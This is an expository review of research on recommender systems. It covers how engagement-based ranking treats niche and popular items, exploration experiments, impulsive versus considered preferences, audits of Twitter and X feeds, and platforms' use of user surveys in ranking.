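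Optimizing the list as a whole doesn't always bring in niche items. The platform in the model of Besbes and colleagues maximizes the chance that a user accepts something from the list, and it still shows two popular items. In that model, a user who passes over one popular item may well like the next, because the random part of each item's value is independent. Adding a second popular item raises the chance of acceptance from 73% to 84.5%, while adding a niche item raises it only to 75.5% for someone who isn't a fan. In Chen and Karger's searches, by contrast, one irrelevant result makes similar results less likely to be relevant. A list-level objective favors variety when the people who reject one popular item tend to reject the others too.

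### Items that never get tried

To score items or lists, a service needs to know how likely people are to accept each item. It learns this mainly by showing the item, and it mostly shows items that already score well. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a closed feedback loop: the recommender and the user reinforce each other's choices, and much of the catalog stays undiscovered.

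When a service overrates a film, it shows the film widely and soon discovers the error, but when it underrates one, it stops showing it and never learns of the mistake. Suppose a service drops any film that fewer than half of its first ten viewers finish. It will wrongly drop about 17% of the films that 60% of all viewers would finish. Niche films are even more likely to be dropped by mistake. If 5% of viewers would love a film, there is a 60% chance that none of the first ten is among them.

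Services can break the loop by *exploration*, which means showing some items mainly to learn about them. Su and colleagues tested it on a short-video platform that serves billions of users. An ordinary A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions of the system, would miss much of the benefit because both groups draw on the same catalog. When exploration in one group turns up a good video, the other group gets it too. They therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group saw only its own part of the catalog. Only one group's system reserved slots for new and little-seen videos.

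Once a video had collected a set number of positive interactions, it lost its reserved slots and had to compete on its own. Over three months, 48% more videos went on to collect over 10,000 further positive interactions with exploration than without it, and 54% more collected over 10 million. The usual system had evidently been missing future hits. But a video with 10 million positive interactions is not niche, so the result is weaker evidence that exploration helps videos with a small, devoted audience than that it finds popular videos sooner.

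To find out whether users benefit from a larger catalog, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalog from each user for four weeks. They estimated the number of satisfied daily users with a model trained on survey answers. That number fell, and the loss grew over time. They infer that enlarging the catalog would help. However, hiding videos at random also removes known favorites, and people may miss those more than they would welcome obscure additions.

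A further test changed the ranking itself. The original model ranked videos by the predicted chance that the user would complete them. The new version still predicted this chance, but it drew each video's score at random from a range around the prediction. The range was wider for videos whose predictions were less certain, so these videos could sometimes reach the top. Over six weeks, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics.

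Exploration can also fail. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that on the shopping platform Taobao, boosting little-seen items brought no significant gain in discovery and put engagement at risk. The ranking models systematically overrated items they had little information about. Recommending items that the system had scored highly in the previous 30 days but never shown worked better. It increased the number of categories users discovered by 3.47% and completed video views by 2.62%. This helps items that narrowly missed the list, but not items that the system underrates. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) also found that choosing items carefully works better than exploring more. In a live test, its method enlarged the recommendable catalog and raised user satisfaction with fewer exploratory showings.

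How much the loop concentrates demand on popular items depends on the algorithm and the product. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening from real Amazon and Last.fm data, retraining eight recommenders every month. They measured concentration by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all sales. With one algorithm on the Amazon data, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when shoppers ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. Concentration changed little in music. An algorithm that recommends items similar to a user's past choices directed some demand toward niche items in both settings.

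Each simulated user's consumption also became less varied over time, even when users ignored the recommender, because they mostly chose among items that were popular or that they had chosen before. A platform whose users settle into a few favorites therefore can't assume that its recommender is the cause.

### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

An experiment at Spotify shows that predicting acceptance can also move people away from the most popular items. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, studied 852,937 premium users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, each user's home page had a shelf of ten podcasts to try. One group got the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country. The other got podcasts picked by a model that used each person's music listening and demographics.

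Users with personalized shelves streamed 28.9% more podcasts. Among those who streamed any, personalization reduced the variety of categories each person heard by 11.5%, measured by Shannon entropy. But it made listeners differ more from one another, by 6.0%, and spread streams more evenly over the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.692 to 0.642.

This fits the earlier point that the penalty for divided tastes disappears once a service can identify the fans. In Besbes and colleagues' model, the platform has to use visits to find them, whereas Spotify already had years of music listening data. The worst case for niche items seems to be a service that has little information about its users and won't take the time to gather more.

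Holtz and colleagues counted what people streamed and followed but did not ask what they thought of it, so the experiment can't show whether listeners were better off. The entire increase in streams came from more people trying a podcast. Those who would have streamed one anyway streamed slightly fewer. The effects also shrank quickly once the experiment ended. It lasted only two weeks and kept recommendations fixed, so a feedback loop could not develop.

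Holtz and colleagues note that an earlier field experiment, by Lee and Hosanagar, found nearly the opposite. In that experiment, introducing a recommender left each person's variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced variety overall. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm, the setting and the measure of variety could all explain the difference. The comparison group probably matters too, because Spotify's personalized shelf replaced a list of hits, which concentrates listening about as much as any recommender could, while Lee and Hosanagar measured the effect of adding a recommender.

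## What people accept in the moment and what they rate highly later

The discussion so far has assumed that users accept items that are good enough for them and decline the rest. But a guest at a party can finish a bowl of potato chips and wish she had stopped at a handful. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) points out that her host may see the empty bowl, conclude that she loves chips and refill it, when she was hoping he would take it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad instead, refilling it would probably have been right.

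The host makes his mistake because the guest's impulses disagree with her considered judgment. He could make it even if there were no spread, with every chip equally good for every guest on every occasion. A platform makes the same mistake if it treats everything people watch as something they are glad to have watched. Neither perfect predictions of their behavior nor good intentions would prevent it.

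### A model with two systems

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who sees a stream of items one at a time. Two parts of her mind determine whether she continues. System 1 is impulsive, and if an item appeals to it, she automatically moves on to the next one. System 2 is deliberate. It decides whether she opens the app, but once she is inside, it can make her leave only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what she really wants.

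Three numbers describe the content. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average to system 2 while system 2 is interested. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability $q$. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". The user could also spend the time on something else, worth $W$ in the time each item takes.

System 2 wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that, she stays until an item fails to appeal to system 1, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. She gains $\bar v - W$ from each item she wanted and loses $W$ on each of the others, so

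$$E(\text{items}) = \frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E(\text{net value}) = \frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net value would be negative, she does not open the app.

Suppose $W$ is 1, $\bar v$ is 2 and $q$ is 0.8, so she wants five items per session. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
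|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | none | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would see every step as an improvement until the last, when she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They also prove that the pattern is general. If only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions has a net value of zero.

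Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If the platform had found content that interests system 2 for longer, keeping $p$ at 0 and raising $q$ to 0.9, sessions would also have averaged ten items, but with a net value of 10. Even the full distribution of session lengths may not show whether she benefits, because swapping the values of $p$ and $q$ leaves it unchanged. Content with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 5/6$ has a net value of 0 to her, while content with $q = 5/6$ and $p = 0.8$ has a net value of 2.

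Retention provides some of the missing information, since a user stops coming when the sessions are no longer worth it. But retention has its own threshold, because in this model she returns whenever she expects a gain above zero. A platform that tracks only whether she returns therefore can't tell a session worth 1 from a session worth 5.

### When engagement is a safe objective

Moreishness is not always bad, because content that appeals to impulse is often more enjoyable too. Suppose an item's average value is $2 + p$, with the other numbers as before. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.55 lengthens sessions from 5 items to 6.2 and increases their net value from 5 to 6.5. If the platform keeps raising $p$ until sessions are as long as possible, they reach about 14.5 items and the net value falls to zero. Longer sessions therefore indicate higher net value only up to a point, and the platform can't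 identify that point from session data.

Kleinberg and colleagues show two possible reasons why the most engaging content isn't always the best. It may be more moreish. Or, without any impulsiveness on the user's part, it may hold system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

They also give conditions under which maximizing engagement is nearly harmless: no content is very moreish, and all content has roughly the same value. More exactly, suppose that $p$ never exceeds $\alpha$ and that the average value of an item is always within $\beta$ of some number $v_0$. If a session with the best available content lasts $T$ items on average, then a platform that maximizes engagement costs the user at most

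$$2\beta T + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, $v_0$ at 2 and five items per session, the loss is at most about 1.2.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If no content is moreish, engagement is also a safe objective when the changes that lengthen sessions always make items better. But the condition of equal value makes the theorem hard to use in defense of recommenders. The complaint that services recommend tolerable items when excellent ones are available presupposes that items differ a lot in value, and the theorem gives no assurance when they do.

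Under this model, a platform could also reduce impulsive use by reminding users to take a break. Kleinberg and colleagues describe such a reminder as an item with little value and little moreishness, which leaves system 2's interest unchanged. Suppose that one item in ten is a break with no value and no appeal to system 1. When $p$ is 0.8, this shortens sessions from 9 items to 8.1 and raises their net value from 1 to 1.9. When $p$ is 0, it lowers the net value from 5 to 4.4, because the user had no trouble stopping and the breaks only interrupt her.

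To learn which case applies, the platform could ask people how long they meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. The difference estimates $p/(1-p)$, but it would be a poor target to minimize because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

All of this is theoretical. The model assumes that the user's deliberate system is right about what is good for her and that she can forecast what a visit will be worth. It doesn't show how often or how much real people's impulses and judgments diverge.

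### Films for tonight and films for later

Some of the best-known evidence comes from *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999), in which people made real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films. According to a popular summary in the Washington Times (2010), people picked three films out of 24, which included lowbrow films such as *Sleepless in Seattle* and *Mrs. Doubtfire* and highbrow ones such as *Schindler's List* and *The Piano*. They had to watch one film immediately, another two days later and the third two days after that. Most people included *Schindler's List* among their three, but most did not choose it for the first day.

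Read and colleagues found that people who chose all their films in advance picked more highbrow ones than people who chose each film just before watching it. They had predicted this from the way people discount the future. A highbrow film takes effort to watch and may reward it only later, so it appeals more when the viewing is further off. A blogger's recollection of a talk about a similar experiment, in *Four weddings and discount rate* (2009), gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. About 60% of people chose the lowbrow film when they were going to watch it that night, and the proportions were roughly reversed when they were going to watch it in a week.

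Impatience explains only part of the difference. Read and colleagues predicted and confirmed that people also like variety when they choose several things at once. That preference alone would lead people to choose a highbrow film or two.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. They used data from Quickflix, an Australian postal DVD rental company. Customers kept an ordered queue of films they wanted and could hold three discs at a time indefinitely without late fees. They added films to the queue to watch later, then decided on the night which of the discs at home to play. The records covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

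To find out which films people felt they should watch and which they simply wanted to watch, Milkman and colleagues paid 145 volunteers to rate films on both counts, then subtracted each film's "want" score from its "should" score. Using the 500 rated films that Quickflix also stocked, they estimated how this difference depended on a film's genre, age and other features, and used those estimates to score all 17,258 films in Quickflix's library. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in Papua New Guinea, scored highest.

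Customers kept "should" films only slightly longer. A film one standard deviation higher on the "should" scale stayed out about 2% longer, or roughly six hours on an average rental of 12 days. Even *Kokoda Frontline* would stay out only 17% longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, or a day and a half. When customers rented two films in a row, they returned them in the opposite order 13.3% of the time if the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3% if it was less of one. The tendency to keep "should" films longer appeared in 55% of customers, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

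The true effect could be larger, because Milkman and colleagues had only the dates on which discs left and came back. A customer who returned a disc after 12 days may have watched it on the first evening or not at all. In many of the pairs, the customer may also have finished the first film before the second arrived, and so had no chance to change her mind.

Both studies measured choices, so they show that people choose differently for tonight and for next week, but not that people who watched the highbrow film were gladder afterwards. A "should" film is also not the same as an excellent one. Once Milkman and colleagues accounted for genre and other features, the average rating that Quickflix customers gave a film did not significantly predict its "should" score. Some people do regret easy choices, though. One reader, David Edelstein, commented on a blog post that compared Netflix rentals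 with the 1999 experiment (Farrell (2004), *More on Netflix*). He wrote that when he was tired he had often chosen gory trash over old foreign films, to his "enduring regret".

### Angry tweets

Critics of social media complain that it makes people angry, but few complain that it is bland. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found good evidence that Twitter does make people angry. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see such tweets.

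The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
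| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the most recent tweets, so the audit does not show that ranking by engagement is worse than not ranking at all. But the improvement is very small for a system that tailors its choices to each user, and Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed. For political tweets, users liked the algorithm's choices less than the most recent ones.

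Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets shown to each user by whether the user had said "yes", "indifferent" or "no" to seeing more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten, and made readers happier. Half of the twenty tweets had already been picked for engagement, and a platform could choose from a much larger pool, so the benefit might be larger or smaller in practice. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

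Ranking by behavior can favor both tolerable films and infuriating tweets because the two systems count different behavior. Viewers finish a film unless something makes them stop, so a service that ranks by completion favors films that give nobody a reason to stop. People reply to a tweet only if something makes them reply, so a tweet that everyone finds all right gets almost no replies, while one that delights some people and enrages others may get many.

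Finishing a film has a low bar and replying to a tweet has a high one, so a wider spread of possible reactions makes the film less likely to be finished and the tweet more likely to get a reply. Users can also reply to posts they don't like, so raising the bar for replies would select more provocative posts, not better ones.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) directly compared several kinds of behavior in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study of 715 X users that Stanford HAI described. They asked the users which of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring or independence of thought, mattered to them, and used a language model to detect the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed expressed values fairly similar to the users' own (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the values in the posts that the algorithm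 promoted from those accounts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15).

The posts people liked matched their values about as well as the accounts they followed did, with correlations of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans. Reposts matched better, at 0.41 and 0.28. Replies were almost unrelated to people's values, with correlations of −0.07 and 0.06.

Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies. But under X's 2023 weights, which counted a reply 27 times as much as a like, replies would have contributed between half and two thirds of the combined score from likes, reposts and replies. With the lower reply weight that X published in August 2026, and the other two weights unchanged, they would contribute between about a quarter and two fifths. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts, but they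 note that nobody has yet tested whether this is the cause. They also have little data on individual behavior, with 961 actions from 149 people, so the finding about replies probably rests on about 65 replies.

### What each signal rewards

Ranking by different user actions favors different items, so which action a service uses matters at least as much as whether it ranks by behavior at all. Video services mostly rely on whether people skip a video, whether they finish it and how long they watch. The video's length or opening affects all three.

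Suppose viewers leave each of three videos at a steady rate. Video A lasts 15 seconds and loses 1% of its remaining viewers every second. Videos B and C both last a minute, but B loses 0.5% a second and C loses 2%. B therefore holds attention best and C worst.

| Video | Viewers who leave within 3 seconds | Viewers who finish | Average watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (15 seconds) | 3% | 86% | 14 seconds |
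| B (60 seconds) | 1.5% | 74% | 52 seconds |
| C (60 seconds) | 6% | 30% | 35 seconds |

A service that ranks by completion puts A above B, because viewers of A have less time to leave. If it ranks by watch time, it puts C above A, even though most people finish A and give up on C before the end. Creators can raise their completion rate by making videos shorter, or their watch time by padding them.

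Comparing each video only with others of the same length removes most of this bias. It creates a smaller one, since a mediocre short video may look good if most short videos are worse.

The two-system model reveals another weakness of watch time. The viewer could have spent her time on something else, but a service that maximizes watch time counts all of it as a benefit. The padded tutorial annoys her because it takes longer than it needs to, and it scores well for the same reason. Even so, watch time was an improvement on clicks, which YouTube had maximized before.

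Early skips put the three videos in the right order, but only because each video in the example loses viewers at a constant rate. In practice, early skips reflect how viewers react to the first few seconds. Ranking by them favors videos with striking openings over ones that start slowly, which may include many of the films that people remember longest.

Clicks and likes require a viewer to act, but when the next video plays automatically, she accepts it by doing nothing. Measured by skips and completion, a video she would never have chosen counts as a success unless it annoys her enough that she skips it. Of the common signals, these two are the most likely to favor items that are merely tolerable.

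Likes and reposts are deliberate, which may be why they fit people's values better in the X data. But people repost things for others to see, and they seem to enjoy passing on attacks on their opponents. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own.

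Popular posts also get more exposure, which makes reactions harder to interpret. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that Twitter's algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets without any likes by about 88%. A post that people would value but few would bother to like may therefore reach a much smaller audience. But the researchers counted likes weeks later, and some of those tweets probably had none because so few people had seen them.

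A platform may be able to show somewhat less provocative content without losing much engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers moved tweets with a lot of political hostility further down the feed. Users liked and shared posts as much as before.

### Five-star documentaries that few people watch

Many people in the industry would say that these findings reflect what people wish they wanted rather than what they want. Netflix took roughly this view in 2017, when it replaced star ratings with thumbs. It also stopped showing members how many stars it predicted they would give a title, and instead showed a percentage match, such as "95% match".

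Todd Yellin, then in charge of product at Netflix, told reporters that members had given three times as many ratings in tests of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. He also said that people would give a documentary five stars and a silly film three, yet watch silly films more often. He thought members' behavior was a more important signal than their ratings.

The new number also meant something different. Five predicted stars meant that a member would probably think a film excellent. If a percentage match estimates how likely she is to enjoy a film, a 98% match means Netflix predicts that she will almost certainly enjoy it, though she may enjoy it only moderately.

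A serious argument supports Yellin's position. Watching a film takes an evening while giving it five stars takes almost no effort, so a person can use ratings to express the taste she would like to have. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements for similar reasons. Milli and colleagues note that stated preferences may fail to predict behavior, and that survey respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. One reader commenting on Farrell's post suggested that subscribers who quit Netflix over unwatched films had let themselves feel guilty about not watching things that were "good for them". On this view, recommending more documentaries would only add to the guilt.

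This argument is strongest against the film studies, where the "should" scores came from strangers, and weaker against the Twitter audit. The tweets that users in the audit said they wanted came less often from their political opponents. They contained less hostility toward the user's own side and about as much toward the other side as before. People who wanted to look good in a survey might have asked for civil posts from the other side, so it is more likely that these answers were sincere. The answers are also a reason not to assume that ranking by stated preferences would be good for society.

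Milkman and colleagues instead reply that customers with good reasons for leaving highbrow films on the shelf would have kept doing so. In fact, the extra time they kept these films shrank as they gained experience with the service, which Milkman and colleagues interpret as people learning to overcome a bias. But customers may also have learned which highbrow films they were never going to watch and stopped ordering them. In that case, experience brought their plans into line with their behavior, as the defenders of behavior would expect.

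The timing of the question also matters. A person who says she would like to see more documentaries is making a prediction, which can easily be too hopeful. If she gives one five stars just after watching it, she is reporting an experience, so wishful thinking is much less of a concern, although she may still exaggerate.

The pattern Yellin described can arise even when everyone rates sincerely. Ratings come mostly from people who chose to watch a title, so a documentary with five stars may be excellent for its small audience and of no interest to anyone else. A single viewer can also honestly rate a documentary above a comedy and still watch more comedies, because she may want something demanding once a month and something easy on most other evenings. Her high rating comes from an evening that suited the documentary, but most of her viewing happens on evenings that don't. A service that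 ranks only by what she will probably play tonight would put comedies at the top every day, unless it could tell which evening was the exception.

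## What platforms found when they asked users

When ratings and viewing disagreed, Netflix relied on viewing. Several video platforms have moved partly in the other direction by predicting how users would answer survey questions about individual items and using those predictions in their rankings. Nearly all the public evidence on how well this works comes from the companies themselves.

### YouTube's changes of objective

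YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012. Its *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly landed on it while channel surfing. In a longer account from 2021, YouTube gave the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and keeps finding people in their bedrooms talking about the match, but the old objective counted each of those clicks as a success.

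When YouTube added watch time to its objective, views immediately fell by 20%. It accepted the loss because it expected viewers to get more out of what they watched. In a post to creators, YouTube said that more watching was a sign of happier viewers and that extra revenue was another benefit. It also warned that making videos shorter or longer would not help, because the system credited each video with its contribution to the whole viewing session. This removes some of the reward for padding, since a bored viewer may leave the site, but it doesn't help viewers who keep watching and later regret it.

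YouTube came to see this as a problem too. The employee who wrote the 2021 account had worked on the recommender for more than a decade and admitted to staying up late watching random videos instead of a language lesson. The company now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and predicts ratings for everyone who doesn't answer. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". The account explains the company's reasons but gives no figures for the accuracy of these predictions or for any rise in ratings.

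Valued watchtime is still measured in minutes, so an hour-long video that a viewer rates four stars contributes six times as much as a ten-minute video she rates five.

### How far answers and behavior diverge

Meta asked Facebook Reels viewers how well a video matched their interests and compared their answers with the rules of thumb it had previously used to infer interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches the rules identified, and the rules identified only 45.4% of the videos that viewers said matched. A new model trained on survey answers raised these figures to 63.2% and 66.1%, and raised the share of all videos classified correctly from 59.5% to 71.5%.

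Together, these percentages imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos counted as a match. For every 1,000 videos, the results were roughly as follows.

| | Old heuristics | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos identified as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Identified matches that viewers confirmed | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The heuristics were a weak baseline for judging the survey model, since guessing "no match" for every video would have been right slightly more often, 61% of the time.

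The heuristics were also not the system that ranked Reels, so the 48.3% does not show how often Facebook's feed suited people's interests. Meta's survey model used the main ranking model's predictions of behavior as inputs, along with some new features, so Meta apparently already had much of the information needed to predict people's answers. It had to learn how to weight that information to fit what people said about the videos, more than how to forecast their behavior.

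*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google, 2025) compared completion with ratings in more than two million cases where users of a large commercial platform had rated an item from one to five. Completion was typically higher for items with higher ratings, but it varied widely at each rating, and items completed to the same degree could have very different ratings. A service can therefore use completion to learn something about how satisfied users are on average and still be badly wrong about a particular item.

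Some of the variation in ratings has little to do with the item. Christakopoulou and colleagues predicted ratings as well from a user's history and circumstances alone as from the item, its creator and the time spent on it, and better from both kinds of information together. Some people probably give high ratings to most things they watch, and predicting this correctly doesn't help a platform choose which video to show them.

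Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, surveys users by asking "Are you satisfied with this video?" They can answer "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that viewers engaged more with videos they rated "Satisfied" than they did with videos on average, and less with those they rated "Dissatisfied". They took this agreement as evidence that the survey is valid.

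Bakhshi and colleagues instead emphasized how little their survey at Meta had in common with engagement, because they wanted a question that would add new information. Both arguments are reasonable, since answers unrelated to behavior might be noise, and a survey would be unnecessary if behavior perfectly predicted the answers.

Their evidence is that the mutual information between people's stated likelihood of returning for similar posts and each engagement signal was below 0.15. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because in natural-log units, two quantities that follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 share mutual information of only about 0.14. Mutual information is also necessarily low for rare actions. If viewers like 3% of the videos they see, the mutual information between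 likes and anything else cannot exceed about 0.13.

At the workshop on non-engagement signals, one platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and users' survey answers. Suppose a service with that correlation picks the video with the highest predicted answer out of 100, and both predictions and answers follow bell curves. The chosen video's actual answer would be about 0.5 standard deviations above average, compared with about 2.5 if the predictions were perfect. A service could therefore adopt the right objective and still recommend fairly ordinary videos because it predicts people's judgments poorly.

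A weak correlation does not prove that people's behavior and judgment conflict, because a viewer may tap an answer carelessly or give a different one on another day. A platform could estimate how much of the disagreement is noise by asking some people about the same video twice.

### Who answers

Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views and gets responses to fewer than 2% of those surveys, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The survey appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that viewers would have seen enough to judge, but it leaves out most videos that people immediately skip. The survey therefore covers videos that viewers had already accepted to some extent, whereas Bakhshi and colleagues also asked about skipped videos.

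In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found that satisfied users of a Google platform were more likely to respond to surveys, which makes the responses unrepresentative of everyone who saw the question. For example, if 3% of satisfied viewers answer and only 1% of dissatisfied ones do, a video that satisfies half its audience will get 75% favorable answers.

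To correct for this, they trained a model to predict each person's chance of answering and gave more weight to answers from people unlikely to respond. In a live test, this reduced the time users spent on unsatisfying items. The improvement was largest among users who rarely answered surveys, though the group that answered most often did slightly worse. Meta weights its survey answers for the same reason.

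### Adding predicted answers to the ranking

Meta now gives a modest boost to reels with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. It also uses the predictions earlier, when choosing which reels to consider. In a test of the new system on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Christakopoulou and colleagues at Google took a recommender that was rewarded for engagement and multiplied that reward by the predicted chance that the user would rate the item four or five stars. If the engagement reward is minutes watched, a ten-minute video with a 90% chance of a good rating earns 9, while a 20-minute video with a 60% chance earns 12, so the longer video still earns more. With this version, people spent less time on unsatisfying items but not significantly more on satisfying ones.

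Christakopoulou and colleagues then gave no reward to items whose chance of a good rating was below 75%. In the example, the longer video gets no reward. Over a month, this version raised satisfied engagement by 0.23% and lowered unsatisfied engagement by 0.93%. Both figures rely on a separate model's predictions of satisfaction, because too few people answered surveys to measure it directly. Dismissals fell by 3.03%, though the system had not been trained on them. The change affected only one of several components that propose items for ranking, which limited its effect.

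Kuaishou's main difficulty was that behavioral data could outweigh the rare survey answers. Li and colleagues set aside a small part of the ranking model to learn from the survey alone. They then used direct preference optimization, a method developed for training language models, to train the main model to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. They tested the result for a week in two parts of the service.

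The table gives the change in the most and least favorable survey answers. For Google, these are five stars and one or two stars.

| Test | Most favorable answers | Least favorable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels | +5.4% | −6.84% |
| Google | +0.48% | −1.89% |
| Kuaishou, first setting | +0.93% | −0.65% |
| Kuaishou, second setting | +0.53% | −1.13% |

All four results went the way the companies hoped. In three of them, bad answers changed by a larger percentage than good ones. This may not mean that the main benefit was the removal of bad videos, because even a small change in a rare answer can be a large percentage change. If 60% of Google's answers were five stars and 10% were one or two, top ratings would have risen by 0.29 percentage points and low ratings would have fallen by only 0.19.

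Meta's gain in engagement is very large for a mature product. Part of it may come from replacing a poor method, if the comparison group still used the old heuristics. At Kuaishou, watch time rose by about half a percent, and later work on Kuaishou's model has found even smaller gains. *DrEM* (2026) added a correction for noisy feedback and raised seven-day retention by 0.020%. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which tested another correction, describes small gains as common in mature recommenders.

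In these tests, survey answers and engagement improved together, so pleasing users seems to have conflicted little with keeping them watching. But the companies' own employees ran the tests, and a company has little commercial reason to publish, or even keep, a change that raises ratings but reduces viewing. The published tests may therefore make the two goals look more compatible than they are.

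### Excellence and spread

These studies provide good evidence that what people accept differs from what they later judge good, but much less evidence on whether recommenders neglect excellent items or favor items whose value varies little.

The increase in five-star answers at Google is the closest any of the tests came to measuring excellence. If half of all answers had been five stars before, a rise of 0.48% would mean about one more for every 400 answers. The excellent items behind this increase could have replaced either bad items or good ones. Only replacing good ones would show that the old system had been recommending good items when excellent ones were available. The system's training treated four and five stars as the same, so it couldn't optimize for five stars specifically.

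Bakhshi and colleagues adjusted each video's ranking score according to $\hat p$, the predicted chance that the viewer would say she was likely to return for similar posts:

$$\text{adjustment}=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } \hat p>0.76\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.38\le\hat p\le 0.76\\ -\beta\,(0.38-\hat p) & \text{if } \hat p<0.38\end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the boost and the demotion. The demotion grows as the predicted chance falls, so a video at 0.05 loses almost twice as much as one at 0.20. Every video above the upper threshold receives the same boost, whether its predicted chance is 0.77 or 0.99.

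That may be sensible when predictions are unreliable. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would get a favorable answer, and the lower one so that 60% of the videos below it would get an unfavorable one. But this kind of boost cannot move a superb video ahead of one that is only safely above the upper threshold. Other survey models don't try to find excellent items. *USM* (2024), for example, describes in-feed surveys meant to limit negative experiences, such as seeing inappropriate content.

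The most relevant finding on spread is Meta's report that its survey model showed people more niche, high-quality videos and fewer generic popular ones. We would expect this shift if the previous ranking had penalized divisive items. But Meta doesn't say how large the shift was, and its survey asked specifically about interests. A video that everyone finds mildly amusing does poorly on that question even if people are happy to watch it, so a question about enjoyment might have favored different videos.

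None of the studies reports how much viewers disagree about the same video. Measuring that would take many answers per video, which are hard to collect because answers are rare and the catalog is large. A platform could start with a few hundred videos, survey enough viewers of each to measure the spread of answers, and compare that spread with how often the system recommends the video. A predicted chance of satisfaction does not show the spread, and Google's 75% threshold could exclude a video that most of its audience would give five stars.

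### Whether people come back

Evidence beyond the 2020 experiments also indicates that people use services less without personalized ranking. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook test in which a mostly chronological feed reduced time on the service by 3% after ten days, and time was still falling when the test ended. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Participants from several platforms reported that retention fell too, and that the effects lasted for months or years.

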